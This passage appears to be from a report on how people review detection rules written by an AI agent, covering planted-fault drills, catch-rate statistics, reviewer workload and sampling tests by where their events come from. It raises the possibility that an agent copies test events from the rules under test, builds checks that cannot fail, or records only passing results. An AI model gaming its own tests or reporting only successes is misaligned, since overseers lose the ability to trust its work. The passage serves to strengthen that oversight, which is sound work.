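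To estimate what share of faults a reviewer catches, someone else could copy 20 sound detection rules and put one fault in each, such as a field name the logs lack or an exclusion that covers the attack. If the reviewer catches ten, the estimated catch rate is 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 27 to 73 percent. If the same reviewer finds three real faults in 119 randomly chosen rules, the best estimate is that six of the 119, or 5 percent, are faulty. Uncertainty about the catch rate alone widens that estimate to between about four and 11 faulty rules.

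If the planted faults are easier to spot than the agent's own, the team will overrate its reviewers, so it should plant copies of mistakes the agent has made. It should also count how many valid rules the reviewers reject, because Hunter and colleagues warn that people may respond to such drills by trusting AI too little.

Planted rules must never go live, so the team can mark them in a record hidden from the reviewer and have the deployment system block them. Hunter and colleagues also recommend explaining the exercise to participants afterwards and watching its effect on morale. Feedback may improve reviewing too. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 percent of the hidden faults in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51 percent in the second, although practice may explain some of the gain.

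Catching a fault may also make people more careful for a while, which would inflate the measured rate. In the same experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had six people, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Spreading planted rules over several weeks would reduce the problem.

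### When the reviewer makes the agent's mistake

A reviewer who, like the agent, associates scheduled tasks with schtasks.exe will write that program in the note of expected evidence, find it in the rule and approve. Writing the note first prevents the agent from influencing the reviewer, but it doesn't correct a belief that both already hold. A second reviewer with the same training may not help either because, as Eckhardt and Lee argued, some questions are hard for everyone. A system administrator who creates scheduled tasks every day is more likely to think of PowerShell. To find out what Windows records, the reviewer should ask for an emulation and read the resulting event.

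The number of rules also makes human review difficult. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. At 10.8 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 rules would take 180 hours, and Mitiga has released at least that many through FORGE. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, but 11 preferred to check in only at key milestones rather than supervise everything.

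### Checking where the tests come from

A reviewer can check a random sample of tests instead of reading every rule. An agent usually tests all its rules the same way, so a fault in its method affects many of them. Suppose a reviewer picks ten tests at random from 1,000 and traces the events in each to their source. If the agent copied the events in all ten from the rules being tested, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that at least 74 percent of the 1,000 tests have the same defect. Someone who approved the 1,000 rules one at a time, with a passing test beside each, might never notice this defect.

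Spot checks of fields work similarly. If one search finds no command lines in the company's 4688 events, every rule that needs them from that log is in doubt, however many tests it has passed. Ten traced tests and a few searches might take an afternoon, and may well be more useful than a month of approvals.

The reviewer should also ask for the record of failed tests. Huntress argues that a check that always passes is not a check. If an agent has tested 1,000 rules and the record contains no failures, either its first drafts are exceptionally good, the tests cannot fail, or the agent records only the passes. The reviewer can test whether the pipeline catches errors by giving it a rule with a field name that doesn't exist in the company's logs. If that rule passes, the team should not treat the other passes as evidence that field names are correct until it has repeated the tests on real events.

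Tracing tests will not find a mistake that affects a single rule, such as a misread threat report. The team still needs to check a random sample of rules for such mistakes, using a reviewer who reads the report before the rule.
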